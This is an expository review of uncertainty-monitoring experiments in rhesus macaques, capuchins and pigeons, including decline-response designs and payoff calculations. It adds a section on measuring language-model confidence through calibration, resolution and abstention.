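# Species differences in uncertainty monitoring, and how self-knowledge in language models changes with scale and training

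## The tests, the species and the measures

Uncertainty monitoring means registering how likely one's own answer is to be wrong. It is part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own perception, memory or knowledge and using the result to control behaviour. A student does both when she doubts her answer to an exam question, skips it and comes back to it later. Psychologists can ask people how sure they are. Animals cannot tell them, so comparative psychologists give animals tests that include some very hard trials, add a way to decline a trial, and look at which trials the animals decline.

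Rhesus macaques decline the trials they are likely to get wrong. Tufted capuchin monkeys mostly answer every trial, or decline a few and only under some conditions. Beran, Perdue and Smith, in *Closing the Gap in Uncertainty Monitoring* (2014), found that most of their capuchins sometimes declined trials, but less than macaques did on the same task. The evidence on pigeons is mixed. Sole, Shettleworth and Bennett, in *Uncertainty in pigeons* (2003), found that pigeons opted out most often on similar stimuli to monkeys and people. But Hampton, in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), judged that pigeons had not reliably shown what monkeys show. Subias, Katsu and Yamada, in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (2024), report broad agreement that great apes and some kinds of macaque monitor some of their own thinking and act on it, but they regard the question as still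 open for capuchins.

An animal that never declines might have no internal signal of uncertainty, might have one but never connect it with the option to decline, or might not mind being wrong very much. The failures of capuchins and pigeons therefore don't necessarily mean that they lack something macaques have, and they leave open what uncertainty monitoring requires.

A similar question applies to language models, because a model that sounds equally confident in every answer may still contain some usable information about which answers are bad. Researchers can also vary a model's size and training, which they can't do with capuchins. Whether the animal and model evidence can sensibly be compared depends a good deal on what each test measures.

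### One trial of the sparse/dense task

Much of the work on macaques and capuchins uses the same visual task, in which the monkey classifies a box of lit pixels on a screen as sparse or dense. Some boxes are easy to classify, but others are so close to the boundary that the monkey can do little better than guess. In the version that *Exploring potential mechanisms underlying the lack of uncertainty monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys* describes, a correct answer earns food and a wrong one brings a timeout, during which the monkey can earn nothing. The monkey can also choose a third option, the uncertainty response, which ends the trial with neither food nor a timeout and starts the next one.

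Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009), in *Animal Metacognition*, identify two features that experiments of this kind share: a mix of easy and difficult trials, and an additional response that lets the animal decline a trial. Both are necessary. If an animal declines a fifth of its trials regardless of difficulty, we can conclude only that it has learned that the third option exists. An animal shows evidence of monitoring when it declines difficult trials more often than easy ones.

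The consequences of declining vary between experiments. In some early ones, the uncertainty response led to an easier trial, which was a mild reward because the animal would probably get that trial right. In others, experimenters reward the animal for declining with less food, or a less attractive kind, than it gets for a correct answer. These differences affect when the animal should decline, which can be worked out with simple algebra.

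Suppose a correct answer has value R to the animal, a timeout has value −T, and the animal's chance of being right on a given trial is p. The average value of answering is then pR − (1 − p)T. Declining brings neither consequence, so its value is zero, and the animal does best to decline whenever p is below T/(R + T). If a timeout is as bad as a pellet is good, this threshold is 0.5. But in a two-choice task 0.5 is also the chance level, the share of correct answers that guessing would give, so p will rarely fall below it. Even an animal with a flawless sense of its own uncertainty would gain almost nothing by declining. If the timeout is twice as bad as the pellet is good, the threshold rises to two thirds and the animal benefits from declining hard trials.

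When declining earns a reward r and errors carry no penalty, the threshold is instead r/R, where R is the reward for a correct answer. Sole and colleagues gave their pigeons six pellets for a correct answer and an intermediate number for the uncertain response. If that number were four, a pigeon should decline whenever its chance of being right was below two thirds.

This leaves out a lot, including the time each option takes, but it shows why a low rate of declining is weak evidence that an animal registers no uncertainty. The rate depends heavily on risk tolerance, the willingness to gamble on an answer when a safer option exists. Monitoring shows up in which trials the animal declines. With this problem in mind, Beran and colleagues made their monkeys search for the largest of six stimuli, because a guess among six is much less likely to be right than a guess between two.

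### The macaque results

The first animal to be given an uncertainty response was a bottlenosed dolphin, in 1995, and monkeys followed soon after. In *The uncertain response in humans and animals*, Smith, Shields and colleagues (1997) gave people and two rhesus monkeys a visual discrimination task. They could choose one of two answers or escape from some trials into easier ones. The first of the study's two procedures was a threshold paradigm, which concentrates on stimuli near the limit of what the observer can tell apart. The people and both monkeys escaped selectively from the difficult trials that left them uncertain.

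The second procedure used a fixed set of stimulus levels, and its results were less consistent. Some people showed the same pattern, but one rarely escaped and gained little by it, and the monkeys differed from each other in a similar way. That person presumably felt uncertain like anyone else, so it would be a mistake to read too much into one capuchin that keeps answering.

A second experiment from 1997, described in Smith and colleagues' 2009 review, weakens the objection that the monkeys had merely learned to avoid boxes of intermediate density, which seldom led to a reward. Rhesus monkeys judged whether two boxes had the same density or different densities. The experimenters mixed trials at several absolute densities, so no particular density marked a trial as hard. The monkeys still declined trials most often when the relation between the boxes was hardest to determine, and their pattern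 of responses correlated at 0.98 with that of six people.

In memory tests, the difficulty comes from remembering rather than from what is on the screen. Hampton (2001), in *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, used delayed matching to sample, in which the subject sees an item, waits, and then picks it from several. He lengthened the wait until the monkeys scored between chance and perfection. At the end of the delay, before the test items appeared, a monkey could choose to take the test and get a favoured food if it was right, or decline and get a less attractive food for certain. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

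The forced trials make the design informative. For example, a monkey that remembers the sample on 60% of trials and otherwise guesses among four pictures will score 70% on forced tests (60% plus a quarter of the remaining 40%). On the tests it chooses, it will also score 70% if it declines at random, but 100% if it declines exactly when it has forgotten. The chosen-forced advantage is the difference between the scores on chosen and forced tests, and it can appear even when every trial looks equally hard from outside.

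Hampton's monkeys were more accurate on tests they chose to take than on tests they were forced to take. To manipulate memory directly, he showed no sample on some trials, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. He also varied the delay, and they declined more often after long delays than after short ones. Most later work on capuchins and pigeons is measured against these results, which came from two monkeys.

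Later experiments have supported this finding in more monkeys. Templer and Hampton (2011), in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, found the same advantage in six monkeys, and it carried over to new kinds of test. *Prospective and concurrent metamemory of familiarity and working memory by rhesus monkeys* reports that six males judged their memory accurately both during the delay and at the test, whether the task favoured actively keeping the item in mind or relying on a sense of familiarity.

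Macaques don't always judge their own memory accurately, though. In a list-memory experiment that Hampton's 2009 review re-examines, two monkeys saw four shapes one after another and then had to indicate whether a probe shape had been among them. Both declined to answer more often when the probe was one of the middle shapes, which monkeys remember worst. But one of them, Baker, also frequently declined when the probe had not been on the list, even though Baker was usually right on those trials.

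### Four criteria, and two abilities

None of these experiments shows what a monkey feels. Hampton therefore defines metacognition by behaviour, with four requirements:

1. There is a primary behaviour that an observer can score for accuracy or efficiency, such as calling a box sparse or dense.
2. The subject's performance on it varies. An animal that is always right gives nothing to correlate with.
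3. There is a secondary behaviour from which an observer can infer monitoring or regulation, such as declining the trial.
4. The experimenter checks explicitly whether the two are correlated. The check is strongest when the experimenter has manipulated what the subject knows, as with the missing samples.

Macaques easily meet this standard, and so does the dolphin. The criteria don't specify a mechanism, so an animal could meet them by learning associations with the stimuli, by noticing its own hesitation, or by something closer to introspection. This helps when comparing very different subjects, but it also means that two species can pass for different reasons.

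The third criterion does not separate monitoring from control. Monitoring means registering a state, here the likelihood of error. Control means acting on it, for example by declining a trial or looking for information. An animal that declines the right trials must be doing some of both, but one that does not decline may lack either ability or simply the motivation. Positive results on uncertainty-response tests are therefore much easier to interpret than negative ones, and most of the capuchin evidence is negative or weak.

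### Where the three species stand

Rhesus macaques (*Macaca mulatta*) are Old World monkeys, which live in Africa and Asia. Capuchins are New World monkeys, which live in Central and South America. The two lineages split roughly 40 million years ago, though estimates vary by several million years in either direction. Apes, including humans, later split from the Old World monkeys, so macaques are more closely related to humans than to capuchins. The lineages leading to pigeons and mammals split much earlier, around 320 million years ago.

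Three species cannot settle how uncertainty monitoring evolved, particularly when each stands for a whole branch of the tree. The pattern in these species would fit an origin among the Old World primates after they split from the New World monkeys, and so would the results with great apes. But Hampton lists dolphins and rats among the animals that have declined difficult perceptual trials, and both are much more distantly related to macaques than capuchins are. If those results reflect the same ability, then it evolved more than once, capuchins lost it, or capuchins have it and the tests don't reliably reveal it.

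The tufted capuchin appears as *Cebus apella* in older papers and as *Sapajus apella* in many newer ones, because taxonomists moved the tufted capuchins into their own genus. Beran and colleagues use the older name.

### Reading a language model's confidence

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities are the most direct measure of its confidence. If a multiple-choice question has options A to D, researchers can read the probability the model assigns to each letter. Confidence in free-form answers is harder to measure because the probability is divided among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It is Paris".

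Two other measures avoid this problem by assessing the answer as a whole. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own proposed answer being true. Researchers show the model the question and its answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and read the probability of "true". P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is the model's estimate, before it answers, of the probability that it can answer correctly. Researchers can obtain this estimate by training an additional output on a record of which questions the model gets right.

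Researchers can also ask the model to state its confidence in words, such as "80% sure". This requires no access to the model's internals, but the model generates the number as text, and it may reflect how people write about confidence more than the model's underlying probabilities. Researchers can also measure abstention, which is when the model declines to answer.

Abstention is the closest equivalent of the uncertainty response, and it is ambiguous in the same way. A model that never abstains may have no information about its own uncertainty, or its training may have made guessing the better policy. P(IK) resembles Hampton's memory test, where the choice comes before the test items, while P(True) is measured after an answer has been proposed. Token probabilities have no counterpart in the animals' behaviour and are more like recordings of brain activity. Finding them informative does not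 show that the model uses them to decide when to abstain.

### Calibration and resolution

Numerical confidence ratings can be scored on two separate measures, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches actual accuracy. A perfectly calibrated subject is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. Resolution is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the average confidence level.

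The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A score of zero is perfect. A common measure of resolution is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. The Brier score depends on both calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower scores are better.

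Suppose two answerers each get six out of ten questions right. The first states 60% confidence every time. The second states 95% on the six it gets right and 85% on the four it gets wrong.

| | First answerer | Second answerer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 60% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 60% | 85% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.29 |

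The first answerer is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, while the second has perfect resolution but is badly overconfident. The first has the better Brier score. The second answerer's calibration error also depends on the binning. It drops from 0.37 to 0.31 if all ten answers go in one bin, where average confidence is 91% and 60% of the answers are correct.

If both can decline questions, the second can refuse everything below 90% and get every remaining question right. The first can only answer all ten or none, because nothing distinguishes one of its answers from another. So although larger models are often better calibrated, it doesn't follow that they are better at choosing which questions to decline.

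The animal tests measure resolution almost exclusively. A macaque that declines the hardest boxes is separating its likely errors from its likely successes, but it never gives a confidence figure that can be checked against its accuracy. How often it declines is a poor substitute, because that rate also depends on how much the monkey wants the pellet and how much it minds the timeout, and an experimenter who sees only the choices cannot easily separate these influences.

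## Capuchins and macaques that may decline a hard trial without reward

Most of what psychologists know about capuchins and the uncertainty response comes from one group of researchers, centred on the Language Research Center at Georgia State University. Between 2009 and 2016 they published four studies in which a capuchin got no food for declining a trial. Declining only saved it time, by removing the risk of a long timeout. The first study found that capuchins hardly ever declined, and the later ones tested ordinary reasons why they might keep answering even if they knew when they were unsure.

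The capuchins come from a small colony, and some took part in more than one study. Five of the ten in the 2015 study had also been in the 2009 one. The results are therefore less independent than they look, but the overlap lets researchers follow individual monkeys from one task to another.

### A rewarded answer for the same boxes

Beran, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *The Psychological Organization of "Uncertainty" Responses and "Middle" Responses*, gave six capuchins two versions of the sparse/dense task. In one, the monkeys could use an uncertainty response to decline the difficult boxes, whose density was close to the boundary. In the other, those boxes formed a third category, and the monkeys earned food for classifying them as "middle."

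In the first experiment, the capuchins readily used the middle response but almost never used the uncertainty response. In the second, the researchers matched the overall pace and reinforcement structure of the two tasks, and five of the six monkeys behaved as before. The sixth, a male called Logan, came to use the uncertainty response appropriately under 90-second timeouts.

The middle response is a useful control because it shows that capuchins can pick out the boxes near the boundary and learn a task with three responses. Its icon also sat in the same place on the screen as the icon for the uncertainty response, so the monkeys weren't just reluctant to move the joystick that way. Whatever kept them from declining was specific to the uncertainty response.

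Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) argued in *The Curious Incident of the Capuchins* that payoffs could not explain the result, even though the middle response could earn food and the uncertainty response could not. They pointed out that the capuchins lost thousands of seconds to timeouts by not declining. In the final experiment, the monkeys had more to gain from the uncertainty response than from the middle response. An animal that maximized food, or minimized its average wait for food, would have declined the difficult trials.

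Smith and colleagues also considered models with adjustable risk tolerance. They conceded that such a model might fit both tasks if it used very different settings for each, but they thought this would leave open the real question of why the monkeys should change so much between two tasks with identical boxes.

But a model of this kind can use the same settings for both tasks. Suppose a pellet is worth 1 to a capuchin and a timeout is worth −0.5. When the monkey can decline, guessing on a boundary box is worth 0.25 on average (half of 1, minus half of 0.5), which is more than the zero it gets for declining. When "middle" is the right answer for the same box, choosing it is worth up to 1, while "sparse" and "dense" both bring a timeout. A monkey whose tolerance for risk stays the same should therefore guess in the first task and choose "middle" in the second.

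The 2009 result is good evidence that capuchins weren't maximising their food, but they may still have known which boxes were hard and not minded gambling on them. This was a poor gamble, because they missed many potential pellets during the long timeouts. A capuchin that took it anyway must have cared much less about lost time than about the chance of a pellet now.

### Waiting times in place of food

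In the usual test, correct answers bring food, whereas declining a trial only avoids a timeout. This is unfair to capuchins if they care a lot about food and little about avoiding a timeout. In *Exploring potential mechanisms underlying the lack of uncertainty monitoring in Capuchin Monkeys* (2015), Bonnie Perdue and three colleagues tried to remove this difference in consequences by making every response to a box affect the wait before a second task.

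The second task was easy. The monkey saw a picture and picked the identical one from four, with the original still on the screen. A correct match earned a pellet and a wrong one brought a 30-second timeout. The capuchins were usually right on 90% to 100% of these trials. This was the only way to earn food, and the matching task always came, whatever the monkey had done with the box. Its response to the box determined only how soon:

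| Response to the box | Wait before the matching task |
|---|---|
| Correct "sparse" or "dense" | None |
| Uncertainty response | 6 seconds |
| Wrong "sparse" or "dense" | 30 seconds |

Declining a trial shortens the monkey's average wait whenever its chance of classifying the box correctly is below 80%. A wrong answer leads to a 30-second wait, so a monkey that answers correctly with probability p waits 30(1 − p) seconds on average. Declining always leads to a 6-second wait, which equals the average wait for answering when p is 0.8. On a box where the monkey can only guess, the average wait for answering is 15 seconds, 9 seconds longer than the wait for declining.

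Ten capuchins took part in each of two experiments. In the first, the boxes had 60 levels of density, from about 400 to about 3,300 lit pixels, and more than half of the trials came from the middle third of the range. The second experiment spread the 60 levels over a narrower range, from about 700 to 2,000 pixels, in case the first had been too easy for the monkeys to bother declining trials. Some monkeys completed a great many trials, including Logan, who did more than 26,000 in the first experiment alone.

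Seven of the ten monkeys in each experiment learned to tell sparse boxes from dense ones, even though a correct classification never earned them food directly. Perdue and colleagues excluded the other three from each analysis. Among the five monkeys that learned the discrimination in both experiments, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 80.9% when the boxes became harder to classify. But the capuchins either ignored the uncertainty response or used it with no clear relation to difficulty.

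Capuchins probably do respond to delays, since they learned a fairly fine visual discrimination when the only immediate benefit was a shorter wait. Perdue and colleagues also noted that the same monkeys had shown consistent preferences, similar to those of rhesus monkeys, in earlier tests of waiting for food.

However, although all three responses affected the same kind of outcome, the monkeys had much more to gain by learning the two discrimination responses than by learning to decline. In the harder experiment, a monkey that answered every trial would wait about 15 seconds per trial if it couldn't tell the boxes apart, but about 5.7 seconds if it was 80.9% accurate. Learning the discrimination therefore saved more than 9 seconds per trial. Declining would have saved only about 3.4 seconds per trial, even if all the errors came from boxes on which the monkey was purely guessing and it declined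 every one of those. In the easier experiment, learning the discrimination saved about 11.6 seconds per trial, and declining could have saved at most 2.

The experiment also does not control for risk tolerance. A capuchin facing a difficult box still had to choose between a certain loss and a gamble, though it now stood to lose seconds instead of pellets. If it preferred a half chance of no wait to a certain wait of 6 seconds, it would answer.

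Some animals might have this preference simply because they value immediate food highly. In a standard model of delay discounting, the value of a reward after a wait of D seconds is 1/(1 + kD), where a larger k means greater impatience. If we ignore the time the matching task takes, a coin-flip guess and the uncertainty response have equal value when k is 0.1. An animal with this k values a pellet ten seconds away half as much as one available now, and a less patient animal should guess. Capuchins are probably more patient than that, since they wait a long time for extra food in other tests, but the calculation shows that the 80% threshold applies only to an animal that wants to keep its total waiting time down.

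The study tested only capuchins. Macaques might have declined the difficult boxes in this version of the task, or they too might have found a guaranteed 6-second wait unattractive. The closest available comparison is between two results from one capuchin, Logan. He had learned to decline appropriately in 2009, when timeouts lasted 90 seconds, but did not do so in 2015, when an error meant a 30-second wait and declining meant a 6-second one. His behaviour fits the idea that capuchins decline only when the stakes are high enough, though one monkey is weak evidence.

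### Making guesses less likely to succeed

Another way to encourage declining is to make guesses less likely to succeed. Beran, Perdue and Smith (2014) had macaques and capuchins search for the largest of six stimuli, so a pure guess was right only one time in six.

Increasing the number of choices from two to six greatly changes when a risk-tolerant animal should decline. With two choices, an animal that can only guess should decline if a timeout is worse for it than a pellet is good. With six, a timeout is five times as likely as a pellet, so the animal should decline if a timeout is more than one fifth as bad as a pellet is good. A capuchin that cares half as much about the timeout as about the pellet should guess with two choices and decline with six.

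All of the macaques selectively avoided the most difficult trials. Some of them had never used an uncertainty response before, so long experience with the procedure can't alone explain their success. Most but not all of the capuchins also declined some trials, but they did so less often than the macaques, and at relatively low rates even on the hardest trials.

The researchers interpreted the adaptive declining as a sign that capuchins also experience uncertainty and can respond to it, though less proficiently than macaques. In a review ten years later, Subias and colleagues cited the same study as confirmation that capuchins are reluctant to use the uncertainty response. The two readings are compatible, because the experiment shows both that the species differ in degree on this task and that the difference persists when guessing becomes a poor strategy.

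The six-shape task is an imperfect test of risk tolerance because the earlier capuchin results came from a different task. To classify the density of a box, a monkey must remember where the boundary is, whereas to find the largest of six shapes it only has to compare shapes on the screen. Capuchins may find it easier to tell when this kind of comparison is difficult, in which case the number of choices would not explain the result.

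### Switching the same monkeys between two choices and six

Beran and colleagues addressed this problem in 2016 by varying the number of choices within a single study. Nine capuchins alternated between two-choice and six-choice tasks in blocks of 1,500 trials. A correct answer or a decline delayed the monkey by 1 second, and an error delayed it by 30 seconds. Five of the nine used the uncertainty response to decline trials. Smith and Beran (2020) write in *Outcome expectancy and suboptimal risky choice in nonhuman primates* that capuchins did not decline when they had two options, but occasionally did when they had six.

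Because each monkey served as its own comparison, this is stronger evidence than the 2014 study gave that the number of choices affects how often capuchins decline. It also shows how much individuals differ, since five monkeys used the response and four didn't. An average would describe neither group, and a small study could easily have ended up with mostly one kind.

Beran and colleagues concluded that capuchins may have access to their own uncertainty but tolerate more risk than macaques do. On this view, a monkey that answers a difficult two-choice trial knows it might be wrong and thinks the gamble is worth taking. We can work out from the timings whether it is.

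### When declining earns more food

A monkey that declines a trial gives up a chance of a pellet, but it also avoids a possible timeout and gets to the next trial sooner. The time saved matters more when the monkey is earning pellets quickly. A monkey that earns a pellet every 10 seconds misses about three pellets during a 30-second timeout, while one that earns a pellet every two minutes misses only a quarter of a pellet on average.

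Let R stand for the monkey's overall rate of earning, in pellets per second (in the earlier formulas, R was the value of a single reward). Each second that passes then costs the monkey R pellets. With the timings from the 2016 study, declining takes 1 second and earns nothing, so its net value is −R. Answering earns p pellets on average. It takes 1 second if the monkey is right and 30 if it is wrong, so its net value is

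p − R[p + 30(1 − p)].

Declining is better when −R is greater than this, which simplifies to p/(1 − p) being below 29R. An error adds 29 extra seconds, so 29R is the number of pellets the monkey could have earned in that time. The rule assumes that the monkey takes as long to decide to decline as it does to decide on an answer.

If the monkey can only guess between two options, p/(1 − p) is 1, and declining is the better choice if R is above 1/29 of a pellet per second, or slightly more than two pellets a minute. For a guess among six options, p/(1 − p) is one fifth, and declining is better if the monkey earns more than one pellet every 145 seconds, which almost any monkey working properly will do.

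How fast a monkey earns rewards depends on its accuracy and speed. The table applies the rule to an imaginary monkey that spends five seconds on each trial, not counting the 1 or 30 seconds that follow. The figures are illustrative calculations, not measurements from the study.

| Accuracy if the monkey answers everything | Pellets per minute | Declining pays when the chance of being right is below |
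|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.1 | 75% |
| 80% | 4.1 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.9 | 58% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 41% |

At 70% accuracy or above, this monkey would earn more by declining trials on which it has a 50% chance of being right. At 60%, declining and guessing earn almost the same, and below that it earns more by guessing. Its frequent errors at that level make it earn slowly, so it loses less by sitting through a timeout.

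A two-choice test can therefore be unfair because it is too difficult. If there are so many hard trials that the monkey earns fewer than two pellets a minute, it earns more by never declining, and its behaviour doesn't show whether it registers uncertainty. A fair test needs enough easy trials for the monkey to earn more by declining hard ones and moving on.

Capuchins can reach the accuracy that a fair test requires. In the harder of the two delay experiments from 2015, they classified about 81% of boxes correctly. At that accuracy and with the 2016 timings, a monkey would earn more food by declining trials on which it had a 50% chance of being right, as long as it spent less than about 17 seconds on each trial, which is a long time for moving a cursor to an icon. A capuchin that answers every trial in a session like this gets less food than it could, and that behavior needs an explanation.

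### How well risk tolerance explains the difference

Risk tolerance would explain why capuchins rarely decline when a guess has an even chance of being right, why they decline more when the chance is one in six, and perhaps why Logan declined under 90-second timeouts but not under milder penalties. It also fits the middle response, as the earlier calculation showed. It doesn't require capuchins to lack an ability that macaques, and probably apes, have.

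An unreliable sense of uncertainty, however, would produce much the same results. Suppose half of the trials in a task are easy and the monkey always gets them right, while on the other half it can only guess. An internal signal marks each trial as easy or hard, but is correct only 70% of the time. When the signal marks a two-choice trial as hard, the monkey has a 65% chance of being right, because 30% of the trials marked hard are actually easy. With six choices, the chance is about 42%.

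Suppose a timeout is one and a half times as bad for this monkey as a pellet is good. It should then decline whenever its chance of being right is below 60%. It will answer every two-choice trial, since its chance is above 60% even on those marked as hard, and it will start declining when there are six choices. Capuchins behave this way, and the monkey does so here without any change in its attitude to risk. A second monkey with the same attitude but a perfectly reliable signal would decline the hard trials in both versions, as macaques tend to.

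| Imaginary monkey | With two choices | With six choices |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable signal, minds timeouts a lot | Declines all the guesses | Declines all the guesses |
| Reliable signal, minds timeouts little | Answers everything | Declines all the guesses |
| Unreliable signal, minds timeouts a lot | Answers everything | Declines 70% of the guesses and 30% of the easy trials |

We therefore can't tell from the change between two choices and six alone whether the capuchins are bold or poorly informed. The 2014 results look slightly more like the last row, because the capuchins still declined less often than macaques when guessing had become a bad bet. But this is weak evidence, because real trials vary gradually in difficulty, and on many of the harder ones a monkey can probably rule out some of the six shapes. A bold monkey with a reliable signal would answer those too.

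Alternatively, Smith and Beran suggest that capuchins may respond carelessly when there are only two options. If either choice often leads to food, the monkey has little reason to pay close attention. More options and more frequent timeouts might make it concentrate. In that case, capuchins' behavior in the most widely used version of the task would reflect low effort rather than a special taste for risk or poor monitoring.

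The obvious way to support the risk-tolerance explanation is to measure how much risk the two species accept when monitoring isn't involved. Researchers have done this mostly in separate experiments. In *Do tufted capuchin monkeys play the odds?*, De Petrillo, Ventricelli and colleagues (2015) offered ten capuchins a choice between a safe option and a risky one, and varied the probability of a good outcome from the risky one. The capuchins were risk-prone overall, though they weren't simply biased towards the risky option.

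Macaques often take risks too, which weakens the idea that capuchins keep answering hard trials because they like gambling. In some well-known experiments, rhesus monkeys preferred an even chance of a large or small drink of juice to a guaranteed medium one. Smith and Beran describe both species as prone to risk, and they also stress that the details of a task can change how much risk an animal takes. A liking for gambling can by itself explain the difference between the species only if capuchins like it more than macaques do in the same task.

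No such comparison was available when Beran and colleagues made their case in 2016, but Smith and Beran have since provided a partial one. They let six macaques and three capuchins choose between two pellets for certain and a one-in-eight chance of eight pellets. The gamble yielded only one pellet on average, so choosing it was a mistake for any animal that wanted as much food as possible. In some sessions, during the delay before the outcome, a symbol on the screen showed the monkey whether its gamble had won. In others, the monkey found out only when the delay ended.

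| Share of risky choices in the last 40 trials of a session | Macaques | Capuchins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome signalled during the delay | 50% | 61% |
| Outcome not signalled | 19% | 55% |

The second row seems to be just what the risk-tolerance explanation predicts. Without a signal, macaques mostly took the safe pellets, while capuchins gambled more than half the time. The capuchins got less food as a result. At these rates, they would average about 1.45 pellets per choice, compared with about 1.8 for the macaques.

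This result calls for caution, however, because only three capuchins were tested. Smith and Beran also report no difference between the species in their pattern of risky choices, although they found that the signals affected macaques more. The capuchins' 55% is also close to chance. Each session used new pictures for the safe and risky options, so the monkeys had to learn again which was which. A capuchin that never learned this, or didn't care, would seem moderately willing to gamble.

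The capuchins paid attention to some parts of the task. Both species could move a cursor to shorten the delay before the outcome, and capuchins did this on only 24% of trials after a signal that they had lost, compared with 91% when they had won. But noticing a symbol that means "no food" doesn't show that they could remember which of two new pictures led to the gamble.

Even a clear difference in this task might not carry over to the uncertainty response. Losing Smith and Beran's gamble means getting no pellets instead of two, while a wrong answer in the sparse/dense task brings a long wait. A monkey could mind one much more than the other. The gamble also has fixed odds that the monkey can learn over many trials, but the odds of answering a hard trial correctly depend on what the monkey can see, which is what it is supposed to be monitoring.

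Hampton is more skeptical about capuchins, writing in a 2019 article that metacognition may not be universal among primates, or at least that it comes much more easily to some species than to others. The second, weaker claim seems about right for the experiments in which declining earns nothing. Some capuchins decline hard trials when guessing is risky enough, which would be surprising if they registered no uncertainty at all. But nobody has shown that capuchins would do as well as macaques if they cared as much about timeouts.

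A better experiment would adjust the penalties until both species declined equally often, and then compare which trials they declined. If capuchins are only more tolerant of risk, they should then pick out their likely errors as accurately as macaques do. If their monitoring is less reliable, they should decline more of the trials they would have got right. Logan's success with 90-second timeouts suggests that longer timeouts can make at least one capuchin decline more often.

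## Pigeons and capuchins that may decline a test for a smaller reward

In the capuchin experiments described so far, a monkey that declined a trial got no food. How often it should have declined therefore depended on how much it minded timeouts, which is hard to measure. In a second kind of experiment, a correct answer earns a large reward, a wrong answer earns nothing, and declining always earns a small reward. Since the main consequences are now amounts of food, we can calculate how likely the animal must be to answer correctly for the test to be the better choice.

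The disadvantage, as Smith and colleagues point out, is that an animal may decline because it likes the small reward, regardless of what it knows about its chances on the test. A high rate of declining therefore doesn't show that an animal monitors its uncertainty, just as the capuchins' low rate didn't show that they lack this ability.

### The break-even accuracy

In 1999, Inman and Shettleworth tested pigeons on delayed matching to sample. *Pigeons Show Metamemory by Requesting Reduced Working Memory Loads* (Iwasaki, Kuroshima and Fujita, 2019) describes the procedure. The pigeon had to pick the sample out of three items. A correct match earned six pellets, and an error led to a timeout. On some trials, the pigeon could decline the test and get three pellets for certain.

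If we ignore the timeout, the pigeon breaks even when its chance of a correct match is 3/6, or 50%. In a later study (2008), Sutton and Shettleworth gave 12 pellets for a correct match and 5 for declining, so the break-even accuracy was 5/12, or about 42%. Timeouts raise these figures, to 57% and 46% if a timeout is as bad for the bird as losing one pellet.

In the 1999 experiment, a guess among three items was right a third of the time, so it earned two pellets on average. A pigeon that had forgotten the sample could get three by declining. Some experiments don't give the animal this incentive. Crystal (2019) describes one in which rats judged whether a noise was short or long, again for six pellets if correct or three for declining. With only two possible answers, a guess earns three pellets on average, the same as declining. Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti (2009), in *Metacognition in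 animals*, note that a rat that maximised its pellets would never decline in this task. The rats did decline, and more often as the noises became harder to classify.

Jozefowiez, Staddon and Cerutti explain this by supposing that each extra pellet is worth less to the rat than the one before. In their model, n pellets have a value of n to the power c, and the model fits the rats' choices best when c is 0.46. Six pellets are then worth 1.38 times as much as three, and the break-even accuracy rises from 50% to 73%. For Sutton and Shettleworth's rewards of 12 and 5 pellets, the same c raises it from 42% to 67%. A break-even accuracy calculated from the number of pellets is therefore exact only if the animal values pellets in proportion to their number.

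The break-even point also applies to each test separately, not to the animal's average. Suppose a pigeon in the 1999 experiment remembers the sample on 40% of tests after a long delay and guesses on the rest. It will be right 60% of the time, which is above break-even. If it knows only that it does fairly well after long delays, it should take every test and earn 3.6 pellets on average. If it can tell which samples it has forgotten, it should decline those tests and take the others, earning 4.2 on average.

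### Choosing before the test or during it

Inman and Shettleworth's pigeons became less accurate as the delay grew. They also declined more often after long delays when the option to decline appeared with the three items, but not when it appeared before the items.

Hampton gives two reasons to be more impressed by an animal that declines a test before seeing it. One is that declining no longer competes with answering. When an animal can see the test and knows the answer, its strong tendency to choose that answer can outweigh any tendency to decline. When it doesn't know, no answer attracts it much, so it is more likely to decline. An animal that sees the test first could therefore decline the right tests without assessing its own memory.

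The other reason is that a difficult test can change the animal's behaviour in ways the animal could notice. According to Smith and colleagues, the dolphin in the first uncertainty-response experiment sometimes swam towards the response paddles so fast on easy trials that its bow wave soaked the electronics, but it hesitated on trials near the limit of its hearing. An animal could learn to decline whenever it notices itself hesitating. Hampton distinguishes this from introspection because anyone watching can see the hesitation too.

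If the animal must choose whether to take the test before the test items appear, no answers compete with declining and the animal has nothing to hesitate over. Hampton applies this condition strictly. In one study, orangutans could decline before the final test, but he doubts that the study measured a judgment made in advance, because the test items were already visible.

The stricter design could miss some real monitoring. People sometimes realise that they have forgotten a face only when they look at several faces and recognise none of them. A pigeon might likewise learn that it has forgotten the sample only when none of the three items looks familiar. Inman and Shettleworth's results fit this idea and response competition equally well, so they aren't good evidence of monitoring. The six male macaques mentioned earlier judged their memory accurately both before and during the test.

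### When the delay gives the answer away

A pigeon may be able to tell how long it has waited before a test. If it often fails after long delays, it can learn to decline those tests without checking whether it remembers the sample. Iwasaki and colleagues raise this possibility for large-billed crows, which declined more memory tests after long delays than after short ones.

The chosen-forced advantage doesn't rule this out unless researchers calculate it separately for each delay. A bird could take 80% of the tests after a short delay and 20% after a long one, choosing at random among tests with the same delay. It would still score higher overall on chosen tests than on forced ones, but only because more of the chosen tests follow short delays.

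| Delay | Accuracy on forced tests | Accuracy on chosen tests |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 90% | 90% |
| Long | 50% | 50% |
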